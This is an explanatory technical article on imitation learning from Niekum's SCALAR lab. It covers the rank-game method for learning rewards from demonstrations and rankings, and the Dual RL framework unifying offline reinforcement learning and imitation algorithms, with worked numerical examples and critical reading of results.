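# Imitation Learning at the SCALAR Lab: Ranking Games and Dual Reinforcement Learning

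## Background: imitation, rewards and visitation distributions

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill from recordings of an expert performing it. In reinforcement learning, the system instead learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. People use imitation because demonstrating a task is often easier than writing a reward for it. Microsoft Research gives the example of a robot learning to open a door. If the reward is 1 for an open door and 0 otherwise, the robot has to try motions until it happens on one that works.

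One line of work on the problem comes from Scott Niekum's group, the Safe, Confident, and Aligned Learning + Robotics Lab (SCALAR) at UMass Amherst. Harshit Sikchi led it as a doctoral student at the University of Texas at Austin, supervised jointly by Niekum and Amy Zhang. Niekum had taught at Austin since 2015 and ran the Personal Autonomous Robotics Lab (PeARL) there before moving to UMass in September 2022. Sikchi, Saran and colleagues (2022) credit PeARL in *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning*, which presents a method for learning from demonstrations and rankings together. Sikchi, Zheng and colleagues (2023) credit SCALAR and Zhang's MIDI Lab at Austin in *Dual RL*, which derives many existing algorithms from one optimisation problem. Sikchi has since finished the doctorate and is a research scientist at OpenAI. The lab's publication list at UMass Amherst includes several 2025 papers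 on learning from human feedback, including safety guarantees for it.

### Returns and visits

All of this work models a task in the same way. At each step the learner is in a state $s$ and takes an action $a$, the environment pays a reward $r(s,a)$, and a new state follows with some probability. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the total reward a policy can expect, with the reward $r_t$ that comes $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1:

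$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots\big]$$

The visitation distribution records how often, with later steps discounted, a policy reaches each state and takes each action there:

$$d^\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\big[p_0(s,a)+\gamma\,p_1(s,a)+\gamma^2 p_2(s,a)+\cdots\big]$$

Here $p_t(s,a)$ is the probability that the policy is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the entries add up to 1.

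For example, a robot in a flat with two rooms, left and right, has two actions, stay and switch. It starts on the left, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. The expert switches immediately and then always stays on the right. The learner also stays once it is on the right, but on the left it chooses either action with equal probability. Its chance of still being on the left after $t$ steps is $0.5^t$, so its expected discounted visits there sum to $1/(1-0.45)$, or about 1.82. Multiplying by $1-\gamma$ normalizes this to about 0.182.

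| Room and action | Expert's $d$ | Learner's $d$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left, stay | 0 | 0.091 |
| Left, switch | 0.1 | 0.091 |
| Right, stay | 0.9 | 0.818 |
| Right, switch | 0 | 0 |

Swapping the order of the sums in the definition of return, so that we add over states and actions first, gives

$$J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}d^\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$$

Return is therefore the average reward under $d$, scaled by a constant (10 in this example). If each step on the right gives a reward of 1 and each step on the left gives 0, the expert's return is 9 and the learner's is 8.18. The difference between two policies' returns depends only on the difference between their visitation distributions, weighted by the reward. A learner that matches the expert's $d$ exactly therefore gets the expert's return under any reward, including one that nobody has specified. The distribution also determines the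 policy, because dividing each entry by the total for its room gives the action probabilities.

Exact matching is the wrong target in practice, though. A handful of recordings leaves most states and actions with a count of zero, and a learner that matched those counts would have to avoid everything the expert happened not to do on camera. Methods minimise a distance between the two distributions instead, usually an f-divergence. This is a family of measures that average, over one distribution, some penalty on the ratio between the two:

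$$D_f(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x Q(x)\,f\!\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right)$$

Here $f$ is any convex function with $f(1)=0$, so the divergence between equal distributions is zero. In the two-room example, with the expert as $P$ and the learner as $Q$, total variation ($f(x)=\tfrac12|x-1|$) is 0.091, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence ($f(x)=x\log x$) is 0.095, and Pearson's $\chi^2$ ($f(x)=(x-1)^2$) is 0.1. KL depends on the order of its arguments and becomes infinite if they are swapped, because the learner sometimes stays on the left and the expert never does.

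### Copying the expert's actions

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to imitate. It applies supervised learning to the recordings, with states as inputs and the expert's actions as labels. It is an offline method, which means it learns from a fixed dataset with no further interaction with the environment. An online method lets the learner act during training and observe the results.

Cloning can fail because the learner's own actions determine which states it sees next. Suppose it errs with probability $\epsilon$ on the states the expert visits. Over $T$ steps, the chance of making any mistake is at most $T\epsilon$, but one mistake can lead to states missing from the expert's recordings, where the learner may keep failing for the rest of the run. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, therefore bound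 the learner's total penalty at $T^2\epsilon$ above the expert's when the penalty per step is at most 1, and cite problems where the gap grows at this rate. With one error per thousand decisions and 100 steps, the bound allows an extra penalty of 10. It would be 0.1 if each mistake affected only the step on which it happened. Their method, DAgger, runs the learner, asks the expert what to do in the states it reached, and retrains on all the data collected so far. The extra penalty then grows linearly with $T$ if the expert could recover quickly from a mistake, but the expert has to be available during training.

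Later work has found both better and worse cases for behavior cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that cloning with the logarithmic loss also achieves linear growth in error, provided that the expert is deterministic, one policy serves all time steps and the class of candidate policies contains the expert. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, showed that such guarantees require an accuracy that is unattainable when actions are continuous, as a robot's joint torques are. They constructed tasks in which any smooth, deterministic imitator makes errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task, even though the system itself damps small disturbances. The proof uses two systems that an imitator cannot distinguish using the recordings, where a controller that imitates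 well in one destabilises the other.

These are worst cases. Foster and colleagues used behaviour cloning to train a simulated walking robot, also with continuous actions, and its performance did not fall as the task grew longer. The exponential result also applies only to learners that have expert data alone and do not know how the environment responds to actions. This condition matters for the rest of Sikchi's work because recordings of other behaviour, even bad behaviour, contain some information about those responses, which is a reason to expect them to help.

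### Inferring a reward

Behaviour cloning does not use rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour is optimal, and then trains a policy on it. Too many reward functions meet this condition, including one that is zero everywhere, which makes all behaviour optimal. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents the classic algorithms, such as maximum margin planning and maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, as different ways to resolve this ambiguity. Many of them are also slow because they solve a full reinforcement learning problem for each candidate reward.

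Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, found a way around the inner loop. They proved that if one places no restriction on the reward, inferring it and then optimising a policy for it yields exactly the expert's visitation distribution. In their proof the reward plays the part of a Lagrange multiplier, a price on each mismatch between learner and expert. One can therefore skip the intermediate step and match the distributions directly, which Sikchi and colleagues write as a game:

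$$\min_\pi\ \max_{f\in\mathcal{R}}\ \mathbb{E}_{d^E}[f(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[f(s,a)]$$

The inner step picks the reward from a class $\mathcal{R}$ that gives the largest gap between expert and learner. The outer step changes the policy to shrink that gap. If the expert's true reward is in the class, the true gap is at most this worst-case gap. In the two-room flat, with rewards limited to between 0 and 1, the worst-case reward is 0 for staying on the left and 1 for everything else. The gap is 0.091, or 0.91 in return, a little more than the 0.82 under the reward used earlier. The gap of 0.091 equals the total variation computed above because the class of allowed rewards determines which distance is minimised.

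Ho and Ermon's algorithm, GAIL, replaces the reward with one derived from a discriminator $D(s,a)$, a classifier that estimates the probability that a state and action came from the learner and not the expert. Training alternates between running the current policy in the environment to train the discriminator to separate its behaviour from the expert's, and updating the policy with a small reinforcement learning step that uses $-\log D$ as the reward. The optimal discriminator is $d^\pi/(d^\pi+d^E)$. In the example, this is 1 for staying on the left, which only the learner does and which therefore gets the lowest reward, and 0.48 for the two things the expert does. With an optimal discriminator, the policy minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another f-divergence.

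In tests on nine simulated control tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance on the harder ones, whatever the number of demonstrations. It matched the expert on a humanoid body, where cloning never got past 60%. Cloning needed less data on Reacher, a simpler task. GAIL's weakness is that it has to learn online, and it used about as much interaction with the environment as the experts had needed to learn from the true reward. It is also a poor source of rewards, because once the learner matches the expert, the ideal discriminator outputs one half everywhere and the reward no longer distinguishes one action from another.

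### Learning from rankings

Demonstrations also show only the best behaviour and do not rank the rest, a limitation that no algorithm removes. In the flat, for example, one policy might stay on the left forever and another might switch rooms at every step. If the reward is 1 for time on the right and 0 for time on the left, the switching policy has a return of 4.7 and the staying policy has a return of 0. If the reward is instead 1 for staying on the right, 0.5 for staying on the left and 0 for switching, the staying policy has a return of 5 and the switching policy has a return of 0. The expert is optimal under both rewards, with a return of 9 each time, so no number of expert recordings could show which of the other two policies is worse, but a single ranking of them would.

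Niekum's group had already built a method on rankings alone. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, wanted a learner that could do better than its demonstrator, which is hard for methods that look for a reward under which the demonstrator is nearly optimal. Their algorithm, T-REX, takes a set of mediocre recordings ordered from worst to best and trains a neural network $\hat r(s)$ so that better recordings get higher totals. The network's totals imply a probability that recording $j$ is better than recording $i$:

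$$P(\tau_i\prec\tau_j)=\frac{\exp\sum_{s\in\tau_j}\hat r(s)}{\exp\sum_{s\in\tau_i}\hat r(s)+\exp\sum_{s\in\tau_j}\hat r(s)}$$

For instance, totals of 2 and 3 give the second recording a probability of 0.73. Training lowers the negative log of this probability over all ranked pairs. Ordinary reinforcement learning then optimises a policy for $\hat r$. Because the reward depends only on states, T-REX can learn without the demonstrator's actions, which is known as learning from observation.

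Brown and colleagues tested it on eight Atari games with 12 demonstrations each, and it beat the best demonstration in seven. In Breakout it scored 221, while the best demonstration scored 32. In Hero it scored 0, while the best demonstration scored 13,235. The Q\*bert result, 32,346 against 800, is the least convincing as reward learning, although it looks like the greatest success. The learned reward tracked the true score poorly, and the policy had learned to repeatedly lure an enemy off the edge of the board.

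The rankings in these tests were also unusually good, because the researchers sorted the recordings by the true score. The recordings came from a program at successive stages of training on that score. When the researchers asked crowd workers to compare the videos instead, between 63% and 88% of the labels were right, depending on the game. Even with these noisy labels, T-REX beat the demonstrator in five of eight games.

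Rankings are easy to collect because judging two attempts takes less skill than making a good one, but many may be needed. Sikchi and colleagues argue that determining a reward over many dimensions takes a great many comparisons, and earlier work on Atari by Christiano and others used thousands of labels collected from people during training. T-REX managed with 12 recordings partly by cutting them into short clips, which turned 66 ordered pairs into 6,000 training examples for most games. However, the clips add no new judgements, and a clip from a better run is not always better than one from a worse run. An expert demonstration would add an example of the task done well, which those 12 recordings lack, but T-REX has no separate way to use one. GAIL, in turn, has no way to use a ranking of two failures.

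## The ranking game: learning a reward from demonstrations and rankings

A demonstration can also count as a ranking of the expert above the learner, because the expert's behaviour is assumed to be at least as good as the learner's. Sikchi and colleagues built their method, rank-game, on this idea, which lets one loss function handle both demonstrations and rankings of failures.

The game has two players in the game-theory sense, meaning two optimisation problems that each depend on the other's solution. The reward player fits a reward function $R$ to a set of rankings. The policy player trains a policy to maximise $R$ by acting in the environment. Each ranking compares two visitation distributions, and a reward satisfies $d^i\preceq d^j$ if its average under $d^i$ is no higher than its average under $d^j$. Each training round runs the current policy, ranks its behaviour below the expert's,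 refits the reward and improves the policy. If the recordings show only the expert's states, the distributions cover states alone and $R$ depends only on the state, so the same procedure works for learning from observation.

### The loss and its optimum

The reward player solves a regression problem:

$$L_k(R)=\mathbb{E}_{(d^i,d^j)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{d^i}\big[R(s,a)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}_{d^j}\big[(R(s,a)-k)^2\big]\Big]$$

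The outer average runs over all pairs in which $d^i$ ranks below $d^j$. The loss pulls the reward towards 0 where the worse behaviour goes and towards $k$ where the better one goes. The user chooses $k$, which sets the scale of the reward. Large rewards make the optimisation less smooth, and small ones make it hard to tell good actions from bad. In Sikchi and colleagues' tests, $k=10$ worked best.

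Suppose the only ranking is the learner below the expert. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero at each state and action gives

$$R^*(s,a)=k\,\frac{d^E(s,a)}{d^E(s,a)+d^\pi(s,a)}$$

With $k=10$, an action that the expert takes with visitation 0.3 and the learner with 0.1 gets a reward of 7.5. In the two-room flat, staying on the left gets 0 and each of the expert's two actions gets 5.24, so the policy player can raise its return by leaving the left room sooner. The fraction in the formula is the probability that GAIL's ideal discriminator assigns to the expert. $L_k$ uses this fraction directly, which keeps the reward between 0 and $k$, whereas GAIL uses a logarithm of the learner's share, and that logarithm is unbounded.

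### A reward that goes flat

Like GAIL's reward, $R^*$ becomes constant once the learner matches the expert. With $k=10$, it equals 5 at every state and action they visit, so it would give a new policy little to learn from. Sikchi and colleagues list as a limitation that they do not learn "reusable robust reward functions". The constant reward probably helps explain this, though this is an inference from the formula that they did not test.

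Earlier work supports the inference. In *f-IRL*, Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) observed that adversarial methods such as GAIL produce a reward that changes throughout training and is useless for training a new policy afterwards.

However, the formula is idealized, because a neural network fitted to finite samples will not be exactly flat, and the loss does not determine the reward where neither the learner nor the expert goes. Rankings of other behaviour also change the optimum. Training new policies on the final rewards from several versions of rank-game would show how much flatness matters.

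Other methods avoid the problem by design. f-IRL adjusts the parameters of a single reward function until a policy trained on it from scratch would match the expert. *ExpertGen* (2026) describes score-matching motion priors, which score the learner's actions with a frozen diffusion model of the expert's actions, so the scores do not flatten as the learner improves.

### Older methods as special cases

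Several earlier algorithms are special cases of the ranking game, each with its own choice of rankings and loss. GAIL uses only the ranking that places the expert above the learner, and its loss maximizes the gap between them instead of aiming for a gap of $k$. T-REX uses only rankings of existing recordings and fits them with the exponential formula given earlier.

*SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) is a looser fit. It gives the learner a constant reward of 1 for the expert's recorded actions and 0 for the learner's own. These rewards are the targets of $L_k$ with $k=1$, but SQIL passes them straight to the reinforcement learning algorithm without learning a reward function. The reward still flattens in the same way. Half of each training batch comes from the expert and half from the learner, so once they behave alike, the same action appears equally often with reward 1 and reward 0.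 Its average reward is then one half, the value of $R^*$ at equal visitation. Reddy and colleagues noticed this decay and found that it did no harm if they stopped training once the loss had settled.

### Two sources of extra rankings

The first source needs no new information. Take a worse trajectory $\tau_i$ and a better one $\tau_j$ of the same length, and blend them step by step:

$$\tau_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\tau_i+\alpha\,\tau_j,\qquad \text{target reward}=\alpha k$$

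Here $\alpha$ is the weight on the better trajectory. (Sikchi and colleagues use a $\lambda$ whose direction differs between their formula and their ordering.) A blend halfway between the two gets a target of $k/2$. The invented ranking is guaranteed to be correct only if the true reward is linear in the state, and a blend of two postures may be one the robot cannot adopt. The blends are therefore best understood as a way to smooth the reward, so that it rises gradually from the learner's behaviour to the expert's.

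In the experiments, Sikchi and colleagues used five blends per pair and a curved schedule with larger steps near the learner's end of the range. With $k=10$, this schedule gives the halfway blend a value of about 6.2, instead of the 5 that equal steps would give. Blending made training steadier and somewhat faster, but they count it among the smaller contributions to their results.

The second source is a fixed set of ranked recordings, called offline rankings. The reward player minimises a weighted sum of two losses, one for the learner against the expert and one for the offline set, in which the expert always ranks highest. Unlike the blends, these rankings add new information, because they can show which failures are closer to success before the learner has tried either. They can also weaken the method's guarantee, because a state that appears in both mediocre and expert recordings gets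 an intermediate target, which can shrink the gap between learner and expert below $k$. Sikchi and colleagues expect the better guidance to make up for this, and they saw no loss of final performance in their tests.

### Policy as leader, reward as leader

The two players can destabilise each other because each one's target moves whenever the other changes. Sikchi and colleagues therefore treat the problem as a Stackelberg game, with either player as the leader. The leader optimises its objective assuming that the follower will respond as well as it can.

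With the policy as leader (PAL), each round fits the reward almost to convergence on the current policy's behaviour, discards older behaviour and then changes the policy a little. With the reward as leader (RAL), the dataset keeps the rankings from every earlier policy, so the reward changes slowly. In principle, RAL should also train the policy for longer in each round, but this slowed learning with soft actor-critic, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm the researchers used, so they settled on a moderate number of updates.

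They compared the two schemes on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, by changing the task after 100,000 steps. When new demonstrations showed the robot hopping backwards, PAL adapted faster, because RAL still had to fit rankings from the old goal. When they made the robot 20% heavier, RAL adapted faster. They attribute this to RAL's reward reflecting many kinds of behaviour, not just the most recent. The explanation is reasonable, but the evidence comes from only one task, with one change of each kind. The older data should also make RAL's reward less flat than PAL's, since early failures keep their low rewards after the learner stops making them.

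### Testing the performance bound

Sikchi and colleagues prove that at an equilibrium of the game, the learner's return is close to the expert's. The version in their appendix is

$$\big|J(\pi^E)-J(\hat\pi)\big|\le\frac{4R^E_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\epsilon_\pi+4R_{\max}\sqrt{2\epsilon_r}}{k}}$$

Here $R^E_{\max}$ is the highest value of the expert's true reward, and $R_{\max}$ is the highest value the learned reward can take. The policy error $\epsilon_\pi$ is how far the policy's return falls short of the best return under the learned reward. The reward error $\epsilon_r$ is how much the loss on a finite sample can differ from the true loss, in units of $2R_{\max}^2$.

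With $\gamma=0.99$, $k=R_{\max}=10$, a reward error of $10^{-4}$ and no policy error, the bound is about 95 times $R^E_{\max}$. The returns of two policies can't differ by more than 100 times $R^E_{\max}$, the highest possible return, so the theorem rules out almost no difference in return here. The version in the body of the paper omits the 2 under the inner root and gives 80 times $R^E_{\max}$.

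Part of the weakness comes from the proof. The divergence it uses is never smaller than the square of the total variation, and the gap in return is at most the total variation times $R^E_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Together, these facts remove the leading factor of 4 and reduce 95 to about 24. The dependence on $\epsilon_r$ is harder to fix. Because of the nested roots, reducing the reward error by a factor of 10,000 makes the bound only ten times smaller. Under Hoeffding's inequality, which Sikchi and colleagues suggest for estimating the error, reducing the error that much takes 100 million times as many samples. The theorem also concerns an equilibrium and does not show that training reaches one. It helps show that the loss has the right target, but the evidence that rank-game works has to come from experiments.

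### Results on simulated walking

The main tests use learning from observation on simulated bodies that have to hop, run or walk. Each method had one expert trajectory without actions and 2 million environment steps, and Sikchi and colleagues averaged the results over 5 random seeds. The scores below are normalised returns, with 0 for a random policy and 100 for the expert. OPOLO is an earlier method that reuses past experience and trains an extra model to infer actions. The "adversarial" rows come from an ablation that uses the older gap-maximising loss in rank-game's training setup.

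| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker | Ant | Humanoid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPOLO | 89.6 | 88.9 | 79.2 | 93.4 | 24.9 |
| f-IRL | 97.5 | 96.1 | 101.2 | 71.2 | 77.9 |
| Adversarial, PAL schedule | 86.5 | 90.7 | 75.6 | 82.4 | 94.5 |
| Adversarial, RAL schedule | 92.3 | 96.8 | 94.4 | 78.1 | 91.3 |
| Rank-game, PAL | 87.1 | 94.1 | 93.9 | 98.9 | 96.8 |
| Rank-game, RAL | 99.3 | 101.1 | 93.2 | 93.2 | 94.5 |

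Rank-game does best on four of the five bodies, with its largest lead on Humanoid, which has the most joints to control. f-IRL does best on Walker. Rank-game also needs fewer steps than earlier methods to reach good performance. Some differences are within the noise, though. PAL's score on Hopper has a standard deviation of 16 across seeds.

The ablation shows that the new loss explains only part of the improvement, and that its contribution varies with the body. On Humanoid, the older loss reaches 94.5 in the new setup, while GAIfO, an observation-only version of GAIL with the same kind of loss, scored 3.9 in its original form. Nearly all of that gain must come from the setup, which limits the range of the reward and trains it more thoroughly between policy updates. The loss appears to matter more on Ant, where PAL scores 98.9 with $L_k$ and 82.4 without it, but the rank-game runs also used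 blended trajectories, so the loss may not account for the whole difference. On Walker under the RAL schedule, the older loss did slightly better.

### Pen and Door

Rankings of failures made the biggest difference on two manipulation tasks. In Pen, a simulated hand has to turn a pen to a given orientation, and in Door, a gripper has to open a door. Success is rare in both, and without the expert's actions the learner has to work out how to produce the motions it sees. None of the earlier observation-only methods learned either task, even with more expert data. Rank-game with blended trajectories also failed, but it solved both tasks when Sikchi and colleagues added 10 ranked trajectories. T-REX failed with 10, 20 or 50 ranked trajectories, so success in these tests required both rankings and expert data.

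Sikchi and colleagues took these trajectories from the training history of a program that had learned the task from its true reward, and sorted them by that same reward. No person ranked them, although Microsoft Research calls the rankings "expert-annotated". Using this method on a new task would require already having a working reward. The results show that a few accurate rankings can be enough, but they don't show that a person could supply them.

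It is unclear how accurate the rankings need to be. On Door, PAL still came close to the expert when the researchers randomly flipped 60% of the comparisons, whereas Brown and colleagues found that T-REX tolerated only about 15% wrong pairs on Hopper. Sikchi and colleagues suggest that noise does little harm because the offline rankings only shape the reward and the expert still determines the optimum. But with 60% of the comparisons backwards, their order is worse than chance, so a learner that still succeeds may be helped mostly by something else, such as seeing many states ranked below the expert's. The paper does not distinguish between these explanations. It also lists as a limitation that rank-game has no way to handle noisy rankings. The Door result does not remove that limitation, because it covers one task with random errors, and people's mistakes tend to be systematic.

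### Learning from observation in 2026

Observation-only imitation of simulated walking has since advanced to much more complex bodies. *FOCUS* (Cândido Ramos, Blondé and colleagues, 2026) used eight recordings without actions to train a humanoid with 152 muscles to nearly the expert's return. The method needs a differentiable simulator, which can calculate how a small change in an action would alter the motion. Baselines without those derivatives, including OPOLO and GAIfO, stayed far below the expert. Rank-game was not among the baselines, so its performance on this body is unknown. FOCUS has so far worked only on repetitive locomotion in simulation, and whether it can learn tasks like Pen and Door is still an open question.

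Work on real robots increasingly uses video of people. In *HumanEgo*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained policies on 30 minutes of first-person video per task, with no robot data, and reached 92.5% average success on four real tasks. In *Ego4WAM* (2026), first training a robot model to predict human video without action labels raised its average success rate on a benchmark from 3.15% to 9.45%. *Ego Guidance* (2026) also found that action-free video helped on unfamiliar robot tasks, and that more video helped more. These methods learn by prediction and do not infer a reward. They also have to deal with the differences between a person's body and a robot's. Rank-game's tests avoided this problem by using the same body for expert and learner. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) argues that earlier observation-only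 methods have not fully solved the problem.

### Rankings without a reward function

Sikchi and Niekum also worked on *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023; presented at ICLR 2024), which learns from rankings without a reward function. T-REX assumes that people prefer the clip with more total reward. If reward comes only at the goal, two clips that never reach it should then look equally good, even if one moves towards the goal and the other away. *Contrastive Preference Learning* assumes instead that people prefer the clip whose actions lose less compared with acting optimally. In a framework that also rewards randomness in the policy, the advantage of an action, meaning its value relative to optimal behaviour, equals $\alpha\log\pi^*(a|s)$, where $\alpha$ sets the weight on randomness. The method can therefore replace the reward in the ranking formula with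 the policy's own log-probabilities and train the policy directly by supervised learning. With state data, synthetic rankings and one comparison for every two clips, it beat the alternatives on five of six simulated robot-arm tasks. With images, it trained 1.6 times faster than a method that first learned a reward, and used 2.1 million parameters instead of 9.6 million. Results with real human rankings were mixed. It scored 109 against 89 for the reward-based method on one Hopper dataset, but 48 against 72 on one Walker dataset. Direct Preference Optimization, a method for training language models on rankings, is the special case in which each clip is one step long and both start from the same state. Because the training objective needs the probability of every recorded action, the method cannot learn from observation alone.

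## Dual RL: one optimisation problem behind offline reinforcement learning and imitation

The methods in *Dual RL* train a policy from recordings. Unlike Contrastive Preference Learning, they start from a reward, which is either known in advance or zero everywhere.

With a known reward, this is offline reinforcement learning. Its main difficulty is that the learner may overrate an action missing from the dataset and cannot try it to find out. A common remedy is to penalise the policy for departing from the data. Sikchi and colleagues apply the penalty to the whole visitation distribution:

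$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[r(s,a)]-\alpha\,D_f(d^\pi\,\|\,d^O)$$

Here $d^O$ is the visitation distribution of the dataset, and $\alpha>0$ sets the weight of the penalty.

### Deriving the dual

The policy affects this objective only through its visitation distribution, so one can search over $d$ directly. However, $d$ has to be a distribution that some policy could produce, which means that the visits to each state must equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere:

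$$\sum_a d(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,p_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}d(s',a')\,P(s|s',a')$$

Here $p_0(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$, and $P$ gives the probability of each transition. In the two-room flat, the expert never starts on the right, so its visits there are $0.9 \times (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.9$, as required, where the 0.1 comes from switching from the left and the 0.9 in the brackets from staying on the right.

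The reward term and these flow constraints are linear in $d$ and the penalty is convex, so the problem is convex. Alan Manne wrote the version without a penalty as a linear program in 1960, and Ofir Nachum and Bo Dai set out the general framework for the penalised version in 2020. Sikchi and colleagues extended this framework by showing that many later algorithms solve the same problem, and used the connection to design new ones.

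The next step removes the constraints. A Lagrange multiplier $V(s)$ puts a price on violating the constraint at state $s$. Adding the price times the violation to the objective, and then minimising over all prices, makes any violation infinitely costly. Grouping the terms that contain $d$ gives

$$\min_V\max_{d\ge0}\ (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[V(s)]+\mathbb{E}_d[\delta_V(s,a)]-\alpha D_f(d\,\|\,d^O)$$

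$$\delta_V(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]-V(s)$$

The residual $\delta_V$ is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current state.

This still averages over $d$, which nobody has samples from. Writing $d$ as a ratio $w$ times $d^O$ turns it into an average over the dataset. The inner problem then splits into a separate one for each state and action, which is to choose $w\ge0$ to maximise $w\delta_V-\alpha f(w)$. The answer comes from the convex conjugate of $f$, here restricted to non-negative $w$:

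$$f_p^*(y)=\max_{w\ge0}\,[\,wy-f(w)\,]$$

For Pearson's $\chi^2$, with $f(w)=(w-1)^2$, the best ratio is $1+y/2$, or 0 if that is negative. The conjugate is $y+y^2/4$ wherever the ratio is positive. Substituting the conjugate gives the form that Sikchi and colleagues call dual-V:

$$\min_V\ (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[V(s)]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{d^O}\big[f_p^*(\delta_V(s,a)/\alpha)\big]$$

This problem has no constraints and needs only starting states and recorded transitions. At the optimum, the ratio is $w=d^*/d^O$, where $d^*$ solves the original problem. Behaviour cloning then recovers the policy by weighting each recorded action by $w$.

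For example, suppose the dataset is the earlier learner's behaviour in the flat, the reward is 1 for each step on the right, the divergence is $\chi^2$ and $\alpha=1$. Staying on the left has a residual of −0.82 and a ratio of 0.59. The other two recorded actions each have a residual of 0.08 and a ratio of 1.04. The new policy stays on the left 36% of the time instead of 50%, and its return rises from 8.18 to 8.52. If $\alpha$ is about 0.41 or less, the ratio for staying on the left is zero and the new policy matches the expert's.

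The other form, dual-Q, holds a policy fixed and writes one constraint for each state and action, so the multipliers become $Q(s,a)$:

$$\max_\pi\min_Q\ (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0,\pi}[Q(s,a)]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{d^O}\!\left[f^*\!\left(\frac{r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[Q(s',a')]-Q(s,a)}{\alpha}\right)\right]$$

Here $f^*$ is the conjugate without the restriction on $w$, which the extra constraints make unnecessary. Dual-Q needs two nested optimisations, but once $Q$ is optimal, the policy gradient computed from only old data equals the one that fresh experience from that policy would give.

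### Adding expert data to soft actor-critic

Sikchi and colleagues tested whether dual methods make better use of old data in online learning. They added 1,000 transitions from expert or human demonstrations to the replay buffer of soft actor-critic (SAC). This helped on Hopper, but on tasks with more action dimensions SAC overestimated values and training became unstable. AlgaeDICE, an earlier dual-Q method, stayed stable when learning from the same data. Its penalty weight $\alpha$ was only 0.001, so a strong penalty cannot explain the difference.

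They suggest that SAC overestimates values in places its current policy does not visit. The test shows the overestimation but does not isolate the cause, because it compares two complete algorithms.

### Older algorithms as special cases

*Dual RL* fits 17 existing algorithms into the framework. For imitation, the reward is set to zero and the expert's visitation distribution is the reference. This leaves only the penalty, so the policy has to match the expert. Solving the dual-Q form with semi-gradient updates, which treat the target value as fixed, gives IQ-Learn, an imitation method that Garg and colleagues had derived by a change of variables. IQ-Learn needs no discriminator, but all its samples come from the expert, so it cannot use suboptimal data.

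Conservative Q-learning (CQL) is an offline method designed to be pessimistic about untried actions. It follows from dual-Q with the $\chi^2$ divergence. The linear part of the conjugate combines with the starting-state term to give

$$\alpha\big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^O,\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{d^O}[Q(s,a)]\big)+\tfrac14\,\mathbb{E}_{d^O}\big[\text{residual}^2\big]$$

Minimising this over $Q$ lowers the scores of the policy's actions relative to those of the recorded actions and keeps the residuals small. CQL's pessimism is therefore equivalent to a penalty for leaving the data's visitation distribution, at least under semi-gradient updates.

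Extreme Q-learning (XQL) follows from dual-V with the KL divergence under semi-gradient updates. Its inventors justified its exponential loss by arguing that errors in value estimates follow a Gumbel distribution, which describes extreme values. In the dual derivation, the exponential is the conjugate of KL, $e^{y-1}$, so a different divergence would change the loss.

The dual RL framework excludes decision transformers and other purely supervised approaches because they have no term that maximises return. It also requires $\alpha>0$ and a fixed reference distribution, which excludes methods such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) that penalise distance from a policy that changes during training.

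### f-DVL and its implicit maximiser

XQL's training is unstable, and the dual view suggests a remedy. At a residual of 10, the gradient of its exponential is $e^9$, or about 8,100. Sikchi and colleagues' method, f-DVL, replaces the exponential with $\max(y^2/4+y,\,0)$ for $\chi^2$ or $\max(y,0)$ for total variation. The gradients at 10 are then 6 and 1. (The algorithm listing in the appendix has $y^2/2$ instead of $y^2/4$, which would make the first gradient 11.)

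f-DVL alternates between two updates. It fits $Q(s,a)$ to the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and then moves $V(s)$ towards the highest $Q$ among the recorded actions. The second update uses an implicit maximiser, a loss whose minimum approximates that highest value without scoring any action outside the data:

$$\min_v\ (1-\lambda)\,v+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\bar f(x-v)\big]$$

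Here $x$ stands for the $Q$ values, $v$ for the estimate and $\bar f$ for one of the two replacement functions. The first term pulls $v$ down, and the second pushes it up whenever some values exceed it. With total variation, the loss is smallest when a fraction $(1-\lambda)/\lambda$ of the values exceed $v$. If the values are 1 to 10 with equal probability, the loss gives 8 at $\lambda=0.8$, 9 at 0.9 and 10 at 0.95. In their offline experiments, Sikchi and colleagues used 0.7 for walking and running tasks and 0.8 elsewhere. At 0.7 the estimate in this example is only 6, so in practice the method targets a good recorded action rather than the best one.

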